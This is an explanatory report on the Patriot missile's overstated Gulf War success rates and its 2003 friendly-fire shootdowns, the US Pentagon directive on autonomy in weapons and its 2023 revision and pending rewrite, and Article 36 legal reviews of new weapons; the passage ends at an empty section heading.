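Ten days before the attack on Dhahran, President George H. W. Bush visited Raytheon's plant in Massachusetts and announced, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" The Army and Raytheon had both lowered their claims by the time The Christian Science Monitor recalled the speech in *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992). The House Committee on Government Operations traced the fall in the official success rate from 100% in *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*.

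| When | Who | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President Bush | 41 of 42 Scuds intercepted |
| After the war | Army, to Congress | 96% |
| December 1991 | Army | Over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | Army | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel; high confidence that Patriot destroyed 25% of the warheads |
| September 1992 | GAO | Strong evidence for about 9% |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. "Intercepted" could mean only that a Patriot had met a Scud. By early 1992, the project manager was counting an engagement as a success if the Patriot destroyed or disabled the Scud's warhead, or pushed it outside the protected area.

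The evidence for his claim of about 70% was poor. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis 1992), GAO's testimony to Congress, described the claim's two main sources. One was a spreadsheet that an Army office had compiled from telephone calls for its own information. In several cases, it listed more warheads destroyed than missiles Iraq had launched. The other was a draft laboratory report based on one engineer's 24 days of work in Saudi Arabia. He reached the craters days or weeks after the impacts, and they had often been filled in by then. The report covered about a third of the Saudi engagements. It counted a warhead as destroyed in the air unless someone had found damage on the ground, although some units had never looked for any.

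The Patriot's computer also misled the crews. The interceptor's warhead sprayed fragments and had to explode within a few meters of a Scud to have a good chance of destroying it. The computer displayed a "probable kill" when the interceptor exploded near the target's calculated position, but the fuse could go off at up to six times the necessary distance. The House committee found that at least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched in the war were fired at debris or false targets.

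The Iraqi Scuds tended to break up as they came down, which produced plenty of debris. They also flew at 6,500 to 7,200 feet a second, compared with 5,200 to 5,900 for the Soviet missiles that Patriot's designers had planned for. Hildreth (1992) reports in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* that the Army described its engineering tests against missile targets as completely successful. Those tests supported the Army's assumption that Patriot would destroy Scuds, but success against one kind of missile is weak evidence of success against a faster one that breaks up in flight.

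Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, used press video of roughly 30% of the engagements in his testimony (Postol, 1992). He argued that the chance of a fragment hitting the warhead falls with the square of the distance, so a miss by 100 meters is 100 times less likely to do damage than a miss by 10. He found that all but two to four of about 25 intercept attempts missed by hundreds of meters. Peter Zimmerman, another expert witness, objected that a Scud moves 35 meters between video frames, so a hit can look like a late explosion behind the target. This is a good reason to distrust small misses on the tape, but it doesn't explain misses of several hundred meters.

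Charles Zraket, a former president of the research company MITRE, made the best argument for the Army's side. A Scud carried 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, enough to demolish most houses, and he thought the populated areas had suffered too little damage for Patriot to have failed. But some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged were also duds, and others came down in the desert or the sea. Israeli officers credited Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps damaging two more.

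GAO then examined the 25% of engagements in which the Army was confident that Patriot had destroyed a warhead. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for about 9% of all engagements. For the other 16%, it found only weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that the Patriot had come close. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) later gave 9% as the share of Scuds that Patriot destroyed, which is a common misreading. GAO had concluded that nobody had collected the data needed to know that share.

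The Army replied that it had been fighting a war, not running a test range. That excuses the missing data, but not the confidence of the Army's claims. The team that scored the Patriot's performance consisted of nine officials from the Patriot program office and related Army offices, together with Raytheon employees. By April 1992, the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 to help with the analysis.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

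Hawley thought the Army came out of the 1991 war "very full of itself." In a 1992 paper, he reviewed research on how people supervise automated machines and warned that using Patriot in automatic mode would lead to trouble. The paper went unpublished, and he failed to persuade the officials he spoke to. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

Shortly before 3 a.m. on March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no reply and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

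The British inquiry found a long list of contributing causes. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes them:

- The classification criteria were too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.
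- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. Every coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.
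- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training dealt with generic threats and not with false alarms.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

The American account was much shorter. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command blamed the transponder and found no negligence by the crew. That is consistent with the British findings but leaves out the criteria and the training. The British also depended on the Americans for evidence. They praised the US Army's cooperation, but the Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report* lists difficulty getting American technical data in a compatible format as one reason the inquiry took 12 months.

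Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy system and fired a missile at the battery, but nobody was hurt.

Commanders now wanted a second check before any launch, so they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. About a week later, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Ding explains that such ghost tracks could appear when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, a fault that no test with a single battery could reveal. The officer directing the fight at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that crews should prepare. But only the standby setting was keeping the system from firing, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor, a newer type with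 its own seeker, found a Navy F/A-18 where the ballistic missile should have been and killed the pilot.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The commanders had added a human check, but to the launchers rather than to the decision to fire. The officer either didn't know or forgot what his order would do.

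### Faults the Army had already seen

The Pentagon asked a panel of outside experts to review Patriot's performance. The Defense Science Board (2005) judged its missile defense a substantial success: Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and none did any damage. It therefore fired at nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft. (Ding's figure of three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements includes the F-16, at which Patriot never fired.)

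The board pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, over 4,000 for each enemy missile. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, a rate invented here for illustration, it would have shown 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a missile symbol on the screen would have been wrong about four times out of five. A crew that had learned to trust the symbol would have been poorly prepared for so many errors. Even the actual rate, two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, would have been nearly impossible to rule out beforehand, because the zero-failure rule would have required over 60,000 trials without a failure.

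That argument doesn't excuse the Army for several of the faults, because they were already known. The encrypted IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had resolved to fix it. Ding cites the defense analyst Paul Scharre, who wrote that operational testing had also shown Patriot confusing aircraft with anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the fault nor told operators about it in training. According to Hawley, operational tests between the two wars produced some of the same kinds of incidents.

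Hawley had a personal stake in this account because it proved him right, but a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. Major General Michael Vane described the crews' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at watching a machine that is almost always right, and slow to take over when it is wrong. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

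### How much incentives explain

Money and reputation explain the claims made in 1991 better than they explain any of the deaths. Raytheon and the program office helped judge their own product, and Hildreth noted that Patriot's reputation helped justify budget requests for its upgrades and for missile defense in general. But the House committee thought many of those who repeated the claims, probably including the president, didn't know they were false. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) also found that manufacturers and the Pentagon had made overstated or unverifiable claims about the F-117 stealth aircraft, the Tomahawk missile and laser-guided bombs. Those claims probably reflected both the interests of weapons sellers and buyers and the confusion of a short war.

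The false success rate may still have contributed to the shootdowns. If Hawley is right, praise for Patriot made the Army complacent, and complacency led it to rely on the automatic mode. But the Army had a sound reason to use that mode anyway. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. The false success rate could instead have made extra training and a more skeptical crew look unnecessary.

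Hawley blames the unfixed faults on program offices that measure themselves by schedule and funding. Most serious testing comes just before a deadline, when there is rarely time or money left for a redesign. Ding agrees and adds that established contractors profit from this way of developing software and resist changing it. Both accounts are plausible, but neither identifies a decision to leave the IFF or the classification criteria alone to save money or meet a deadline. Ding comes closest by quoting an earlier GAO finding that the Army had gone ahead with Patriot production despite major problems in tests.

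The IFF fault may have persisted because the equipment had to work across the aircraft and radars of several services and allies, so no single program would have received credit for fixing it. The Army, not Raytheon, shortened the training and sent a battery to war without its communications equipment. On the public evidence, those decisions did at least as much harm as any contract terms.

### What changed afterwards

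After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and the units fired no more missiles in that campaign. The Air Force still controlled Patriot engagements when Hawley wrote in 2017. The Army added more oversight of decisions to fire, updated the software and displays, and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. The Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the inquiry's findings recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. In 2012, nine years after the shootdowns, the Pentagon issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, meant to reduce unintended engagements.

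Hawley thought the changes to training were too small. The Army had added material to its old courses without making them much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Oversight of the upgrades was also weaker than for a new weapon. GAO's *Oversight Mechanism Needed to Track Progress and Provide Accountability* recommended that any further Patriot development receive oversight similar to that for major programs. Hawley was still seeing incidents like those of 2003 in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

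## The US directive on autonomy in weapons, 2012 to 2026

In November 2012, nine years after the Patriot shootdowns, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which created an extra approval, known as senior review, for some weapons that pick their own targets. Patriot would not have needed this review because, as Breaking Defense pointed out, the directive exempts automatic defenses against attacks too fast for a human operator. The directive's rules on testing, training and displays do cover such weapons, though, and many of the faults of 2003 fell under one of those three areas.

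The Pentagon rewrote the directive in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) was still the latest public version in early December 2026, three months after President Donald Trump's deadline for updating it. Its requirements apply to officials, not companies, and it has no rules on what a supplier earns or who holds the test data. It affects suppliers mainly through the approvals their products need.

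### Which weapons count as autonomous

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by who chooses the target, regardless of how sophisticated its software is. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and rank targets, time the shot and guide itself to the target, as long as an operator has chosen what to hit. The operator may choose a "specific target group" instead of a single target, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

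Some fire-and-forget missiles are hard to classify as semi-autonomous or autonomous because they find their target only after launch, when a seeker switches on and searches an area of ground, sea or sky. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in that area when the seeker switches on. On this reading, a missile is semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a lone ship on the open sea, but the same missile would be autonomous if the crew fired it into a busy strait without first choosing a target.

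Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case that the directive leaves open. A reconnaissance aircraft spots a tank formation and a commander sends a drone swarm to destroy it, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives 20 minutes later. At an assumed 30 kilometers an hour, each tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometers of its original position, an area of about 314 square kilometers (π × 10²). A tank found there may not belong to the formation the commander chose. The directive sets no limit on how far the swarm may search before it is, in effect, choosing the targets.

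### Human judgment and testing

The directive requires every weapon it covers, autonomous or not, to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not define "appropriate." The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls the word flexible, because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without approving each shot.

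Even Pentagon officials misdescribe this rule. In June 2026, one told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the directive has always kept a human operator "in the loop," a phrase it does not contain. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, has tried to correct this mistake for years. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) gives the example of a future air-to-air missile. A commander authorizes force and a pilot launches the missile, which then finds an enemy aircraft by computer vision and cannot be recalled. Horowitz counts both the commander's decision and the pilot's as human judgment.

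If the last human decision comes before launch, it can only be as good as the commander's knowledge of how the weapon will behave, and much of that knowledge comes from tests. The directive requires verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational testing against an enemy who adapts. Testers must also look for unanticipated behavior. These requirements apply on every acquisition track, including the middle tier, whether or not the operational test office oversees the program.

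The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, stays within its limits of time and area, and is robust enough to minimize failures. The directive gives no figure for this confidence. Under the zero-failure rule, 95% confidence in a failure rate below 1% requires 299 trials without a failure, but a rate below 5% requires only 59, and a program could argue that either was sufficient. Minimizing failures means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while carrying out the mission. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

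The rules on retesting treat a weapon as a set of operating states, such as searching, tracking and attacking, and a table of which state can follow which. A weapon with ten states has up to 10 × 9 = 90 possible transitions. An eleventh state adds up to 20 more, so a small new feature can create many untested transitions. After initial operational testing, the test office can order tests of each new state and sometimes a retest of the whole weapon.

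This scheme suits conventional software better than neural networks. Retraining a network can change which objects it identifies as tanks without adding any states. For such cases the directive imposes only a general duty to identify "other relevant changes" and to monitor whether the weapon needs more testing. It also requires a test showing that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI-enabled weapon with new data. This helps when an enemy has found a weakness, but every such update raises the question of whether to retest the weapon.

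### Senior review, step by step

A military service that wants an autonomous weapon not covered by the exemptions must submit it to the Pentagon's under secretary for policy before formal development begins. In a major program, that means before Milestone B, the decision to begin full engineering work. The weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

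At this point they are judging a design and plans. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets. The weapon must break off an attack or ask an operator for input if it can't finish the attack within its limits. They also check the testing plans and a preliminary legal review.

The service submits the weapon for review again before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary. This time the three officials need evidence that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behavior. Training must be ready, lawyers must have completed their review, and someone must be monitoring the environment and the data for changes that could cause failures.

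All three officials must approve each time, so any one of them can stop the weapon. The operational test office has no vote, but it has a representative on a working group that, as Horowitz told Breaking Defense, assembles the information the senior officials need. Contractors cannot join this group, which is limited to federal employees and active-duty troops. But one of the three votes before fielding belongs to the official in charge of acquisition, whose own organization may be waiting for the weapon.

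Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

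The last three may engage only materiel (equipment, not people). All four still go through the ordinary purchasing reviews and the directive's testing. Horowitz considers these checks sufficient for defensive weapons, which navies and armies have used for decades. Patriot's history gives some reason to doubt this. Operational testing had shown before 2003 that the system confused aircraft and missiles, and the Army went to war without fixing the problem.

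The deputy defense secretary can also waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if any of the four reviewing officials requests it. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts.

None of this restricts research, experiments or prototypes. A company can build an autonomous weapon and demonstrate it to generals before anyone reviews it. A weapon developed with the company's own money would apparently face only the second review, since the directive requires both for weapons that the department develops and then fields. A service can't avoid the second review by calling the weapon a prototype, because fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use. But the later the first review comes, the more money and reputation the company and the service stand to lose if the weapon isn't approved.

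### Three weapons in the flowchart

The 2023 directive includes a flowchart of four questions that roughly correspond to the exemptions. A weapon goes to senior review only if the answer to all four is no. Otherwise, it follows the ordinary process.

The first example is a rapid-fire gun on a destroyer, such as the Navy's Phalanx, which dates from 1980. An operator normally controls the gun, but when more missiles arrive than a person can handle, he switches it to automatic and watches, ready to stop it. The gun is exempt because an operator supervises it and it defends a crewed ship against objects. It would lose the exemption if the Navy wanted to send it out to hunt enemy boats on its own, or if the operator could no longer intervene.

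The second weapon is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area and then dives into a target. The operator watches its video and selects a truck. If jamming cuts the radio link, the munition may continue to the truck it was following. This weapon is semi-autonomous and also exempt. But if the designers intend it to look for another truck when the first one disappears into a garage, it has an autonomous mode and loses the exemption.

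In a March 2026 interview (Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*), Horowitz described a third munition, which flies to an area and runs one image after another through a classifier until it recognizes a Russian tank, then destroys it. No operator selected that tank, the munition isn't defending anything, and its force is lethal. The answers to all four questions are therefore no, so it needs review. The officials might well approve a weapon like this for a desert with no civilian traffic. If engineers later substantially changed its algorithms or target list, it would need both reviews again.

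### How a label can replace a review

The second and third munitions could be the same aircraft with nearly the same software. Adding a step in which the operator confirms each target turns an autonomous weapon into a semi-autonomous one. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, which the American company Anduril has marketed as able to complete a mission with an operator merely supervising. Anduril's chief executive, however, said in 2023 that the operator made the final decision to attack.

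Exemption depends on how a weapon is "intended" to work, and the service that wants the weapon makes the first judgment about that. Pentagon rules are supposed to make the service document its reasoning before development and again before fielding. The service may ask the working group for advice, but the directive doesn't require it to. A supplier whose product counts as semi-autonomous spares its customer two rounds of approval and the chance that one of three senior officials will refuse. This incentive matters even if nobody lies, because many designs fall near the line and everyone involved in the sale would prefer to classify them as semi-autonomous.

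The supplier could later offer an update that removes the confirmation step. The directive would then require senior review, but the service would already own the weapons and have crews trained to use them. A war might also create the urgent need required for a waiver. Just Security argues that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, but gives no example of a firm choosing a label to avoid review. A confirmation step can also be a worthwhile safeguard for a weapon that isn't ready to work alone.

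Defensive exemptions can also be read broadly. In Breaking Defense, Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, described a hypothetical robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without having gone through senior review, because tanks are materiel, even though they have people inside.

The public record does not show how many reviews, refusals or waivers there have been. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review." When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

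The 2019 statement could mean that exemptions or waivers covered every weapon that might have needed review, or that programs avoided designs that would require one. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, reports that some Pentagon leaders saw the original directive as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons. The directive may therefore have discouraged some of these weapons without anyone holding a review.

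### What changed in 2023

The Pentagon has to renew, revise or cancel its directives every ten years, and Horowitz attributed the timing of the 2023 revision to that rule. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had already laid down the basic structure, including the two rounds of senior review. The main differences are in the details:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
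| Approval | The same three officials both times | Research under secretary before development, acquisition under secretary before fielding, plus two others each time |
| Exempt defenses | Protect crewed platforms and staffed bases | Also protect uncrewed vehicles; weapon may be away from the base it defends |
| Lost radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | No separate rule |
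| Modified weapons | No detailed rule | New review if algorithms, missions, settings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially |
| New operating states | Must undergo testing | Must undergo testing as the operational test office directs |
| Waiver | Can't cover the legal review | No such exception |

Some of these matter less than they appear to. A weapon designed to choose new targets when it loses contact has an autonomous mode, so it would need senior review under the 2023 text anyway. A waiver can now cover the legal review that the senior officials check, but a separate paragraph still requires the services to have lawyers review every such weapon they buy.

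The wider exemptions matter more. The Navy could now move the destroyer's gun to an uncrewed vessel without the senior review that the old text required. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst who has long favored military drones, noted that the supervisor of a networked defense no longer has to be near the weapon. According to Breaking Defense, such a weapon may still fire if the network fails and nobody at the site is watching. That could save a base whose communications an enemy has jammed, but it could also lead to accidents like those of 2003. The change to retesting also gives more discretion to an office whose staff the Pentagon cut sharply two years later.

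Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (2023) objected to much of the new wording. Testing no longer had to "ensure" that weapons were robust, only to give "sufficient confidence" that they were. Statisticians would probably prefer the new phrase, because no number of trials can ensure robustness, but it is a weaker requirement without a stated level of confidence. The revision also removed several references to "control." A Pentagon official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment.

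The group also feared that the new definition of an unintended engagement covered only attacks on the wrong target and left out harm to civilians near the intended target. This reading seems mistaken, because the definition still includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

### Whether the directive is strict enough

Human Rights Watch's larger complaint is that the directive prohibits nothing. Officials may approve a weapon that selects and kills people without a human choosing them, or waive the review. The group wants a treaty that bans weapons aimed at people and requires "meaningful human control" over the rest. It also points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department and not the CIA, which has used armed drones.

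Horowitz agrees that the directive bans no weapon, and he approves. He describes senior review as a simple checklist of requirements any weapon should meet, such as working reliably and being usable within the law. He thinks an autonomous weapon should not be in service if it couldn't pass, but sees no reason for special suspicion if it could. He expects weapons that attack ships and aircraft to pass more easily than ones that attack individual people, and thinks an autonomous tank would be among the hardest weapons to build and test. He rejects "meaningful human control" because many accepted weapons don't meet it. For example, a radar-homing missile from the 1980s has no human supervision after launch, even if its target radar is on the roof of a school.

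(Not everyone has described the review as simple. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from a Washington think tank, called it "incredibly rigorous." Without a published example it is hard to say which description fits.)

In the interview with Schneider, Horowitz also argued that nobody wants weapons to work more than the military does, because commanders and operators may die if the weapons fail. The people who sell weapons don't face that risk. But the people who approve a weapon seldom depend on it in battle either. The Army ordered the Sergeant York before testing it realistically, although it had strong reasons to want the gun to work. The directive's best protection against this is that two of the three approvals before fielding come from outside both the service and the acquisition office. The Pentagon has published nothing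 that shows whether those two officials would stop a weapon that a service badly wanted, which is the main thing an outsider would need to know.

### What Congress requires and may require

Congress has tried to make the process more visible. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The following year's act also requires an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

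AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary to tell the committees about any waiver within 30 days of granting it. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. Congress can't use the notice to block a waiver, and troops may already be using the weapon by the time the notice arrives. The section doesn't require notice when a service decides that a weapon is semi-autonomous or otherwise exempt, though that is the easier way to avoid senior review.

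In June 2026, the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed going much further. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would put both reviews and most of the directive's testing duties into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer remove them by signing a new directive. The first review would come before prototyping, earlier than it does now, and each approval would expire after three years. Weapons that the Pentagon had approved or exempted under the directive would need a new review unless they qualified for one of the bill's own exceptions.

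The bill is looser than the directive in other respects. The research under secretary would conduct the reviews and consult the vice chairman only on the second, so fewer people could refuse approval. The bill's exception for supervised defenses against fast attacks doesn't specify what the weapon must be defending. Another exception would allow a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the secretary found it safer than the supervised alternatives and no defense committee objected within 30 days.

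The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this text into its draft of the annual defense act on June 10. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and would create a central store of reports on failures and near misses. Those records could be valuable after an accident. In 1991, American Patriot units refused to connect the recorders they had.

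The draft would also make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work in realistic conditions. The same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave more of the decisions to the department. Liang thought final passage of the Senate's text was uncertain.

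### The missing rewrite

Trump had already ordered an update when the Senate committee acted. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on June 5, gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue a new version of the directive and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum also sets terms for companies that supply AI. It calls for both rigorous testing and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so officials could cite it to justify either a stricter directive or a looser one.

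Horowitz thought an update made sense because the technology was changing quickly and the public was now reading a document meant for officials. He added in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Nguyen, that everything depended on the update's substance. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what was going into the update, and told NOTUS in June that he had received no answer.

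Just Security called for a clearer limit on what counts as a specific target group, which would leave less room for choosing a convenient label. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued that the Pentagon should count software as an autonomous weapon if it can choose targets and direct drones to attack them without an operator. This would bring suppliers that build no drones or missiles under senior review. The same paper urged the military to experiment with autonomy faster, so the wider definition was not meant to slow that work.

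The 90 days ran out on September 3, 2026, and no new text had become public by early December. The Pentagon might have finished a new text without releasing it. If so, the 2024 law would require the Pentagon to inform the defense committees.

The Pentagon moved faster on other plans for autonomous weapons. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up their adoption. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a November 30 memo set October 1, 2027, as the command's start date. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) described an earlier memo directing officials who review counter-drone equipment to treat any delay as an operational risk. Supervised weapons that shoot down drones over a staffed base are already generally exempt from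 senior review, so the pressure to hurry their approval falls on the ordinary safety reviews.

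## Legal review of new weapons

A weapon that is exempt from senior review must still pass a legal review. Before a state fields a new weapon, its lawyers check whether its forces could use the weapon without breaking international law. In principle a negative opinion stops the weapon, since the state would be paying for something it could not lawfully use. But the lawyers rely on engineers to tell them how well a drone recognizes its targets, and the engineers who know most about this usually work for the company that sells the drone.

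### What Article 36 requires

The duty to review comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Under its Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether using it would be illegal "in some or all circumstances." The duty also covers imported weapons, so a buyer can't simply adopt the seller's review.

About 175 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Australia, China and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law obliges those countries to review weapons anyway. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006) that every state should review its weapons, because a state that doesn't know what they do can't be sure of obeying the rules that bind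 it.

Article 36 binds states, not companies, and doesn't require a state to publish or share its findings. Lawyers don't have to imagine every way soldiers might misuse a weapon, because the ICRC's commentary on the protocol limits the review to normal, expected use. That limit is sensible for a rifle, but the review of a drone that picks its own targets depends heavily on who describes the expected use, and the first description tends to come from the people who want to sell or buy the drone.

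### American, British and Australian practice

The Pentagon has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, three years before the protocol existed. Lawyers in the service that wants the weapon normally conduct the reviews. Under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, they ask whether a specific rule bans this type of weapon, whether its intended use is calculated to cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that forces could not use it in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. The directive on autonomy adds a preliminary legal review before development.

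Military lawyers at the British Ministry of Defence's doctrine center advise at several points in a purchase, according to the ministry's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016). They ask similar questions, and also consider environmental damage and whether the law seems likely to change. Australia described its procedure to UN delegates in *The Australian Article 36 Review Process* (2018). In a second paper, from 2019, Australia presented legal review as one layer in a "system of control" that runs from design through training to use in battle.

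| | United States | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Pentagon policy | Article 36 | Article 36 |
| Reviewers | Lawyers of the service buying the weapon | Military lawyers at a central office | Defence Department lawyers |
| Could the defense minister abolish reviews? | Yes, by changing policy | Not without breaching the treaty | Not without breaching the treaty |

The three procedures are more alike than the table suggests, but the same weapon can pass review in one country and fail in another. Britain and Australia have joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions and the United States hasn't, so American lawyers could approve a cluster bomb that British lawyers would have to reject. An American company therefore can't promise a foreign customer that its product is lawful for that customer to use just because the Pentagon bought it.

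Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), issued in November 2024, requires "ambitious, safe and responsible" practices in every defense project that includes AI, not only in weapons. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), report that each British command then named a senior officer to put these principles into effect. But Britain's new procurement model doesn't spell out how buyers should apply them. It sets time limits of five years for equipment and three for digital programs, and makes it normal to field a minimum version first and improve it later. Lawyers who review that first version would therefore be approving a product that its makers already planned to change.

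### What the lawyers need to know

Suppose a state wants to buy a drone that searches an area for armored vehicles and attacks them without an operator's approval. If lawyers are involved while officers are still writing the requirement, they can ask for features that would make lawful use easier, such as a limit on the search area. They can also have the buyer write tests into the contract.

Their first question, whether any treaty bans the weapon, takes a description of the drone and its warhead. The second, on unnecessary suffering, takes evidence about wounds. Neither depends much on the drone's software. The difficulty begins when they ask whether troops can aim the weapon at military targets and limit its effects. The ICRC's guide tells reviewers to look at accuracy, reliability and the area a weapon affects. For this drone, they need to know:

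- how often it recognizes an armored vehicle and how often it mistakes something else for one;
- how those figures change with terrain, weather, camouflage and jamming;
- how often it leaves its search area or fails to break off an attack when told to;
- what the warhead does to people nearby, and whether a drone that misses might explode later.

A single accuracy score gives lawyers almost none of the information they need for a legal review. If 95% of test images show empty desert and the rest show vehicles, software that never reports a vehicle is 95% accurate. The lawyers need the errors listed by type and setting, and a description of what the testers left out.

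Government testers can supply some of this information, but the company often holds the training data, the records of early failures and the details of the code. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that states need their own capacity to test suppliers' claims. They also point to the contract, which sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove. In 2022 a Pentagon strategy called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and fixing AI that fails to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. Goussac and Boulanin found it unclear how officials would apply such guidance when they have only 18 to 24 months to field a system.

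### How the dependence gets worse

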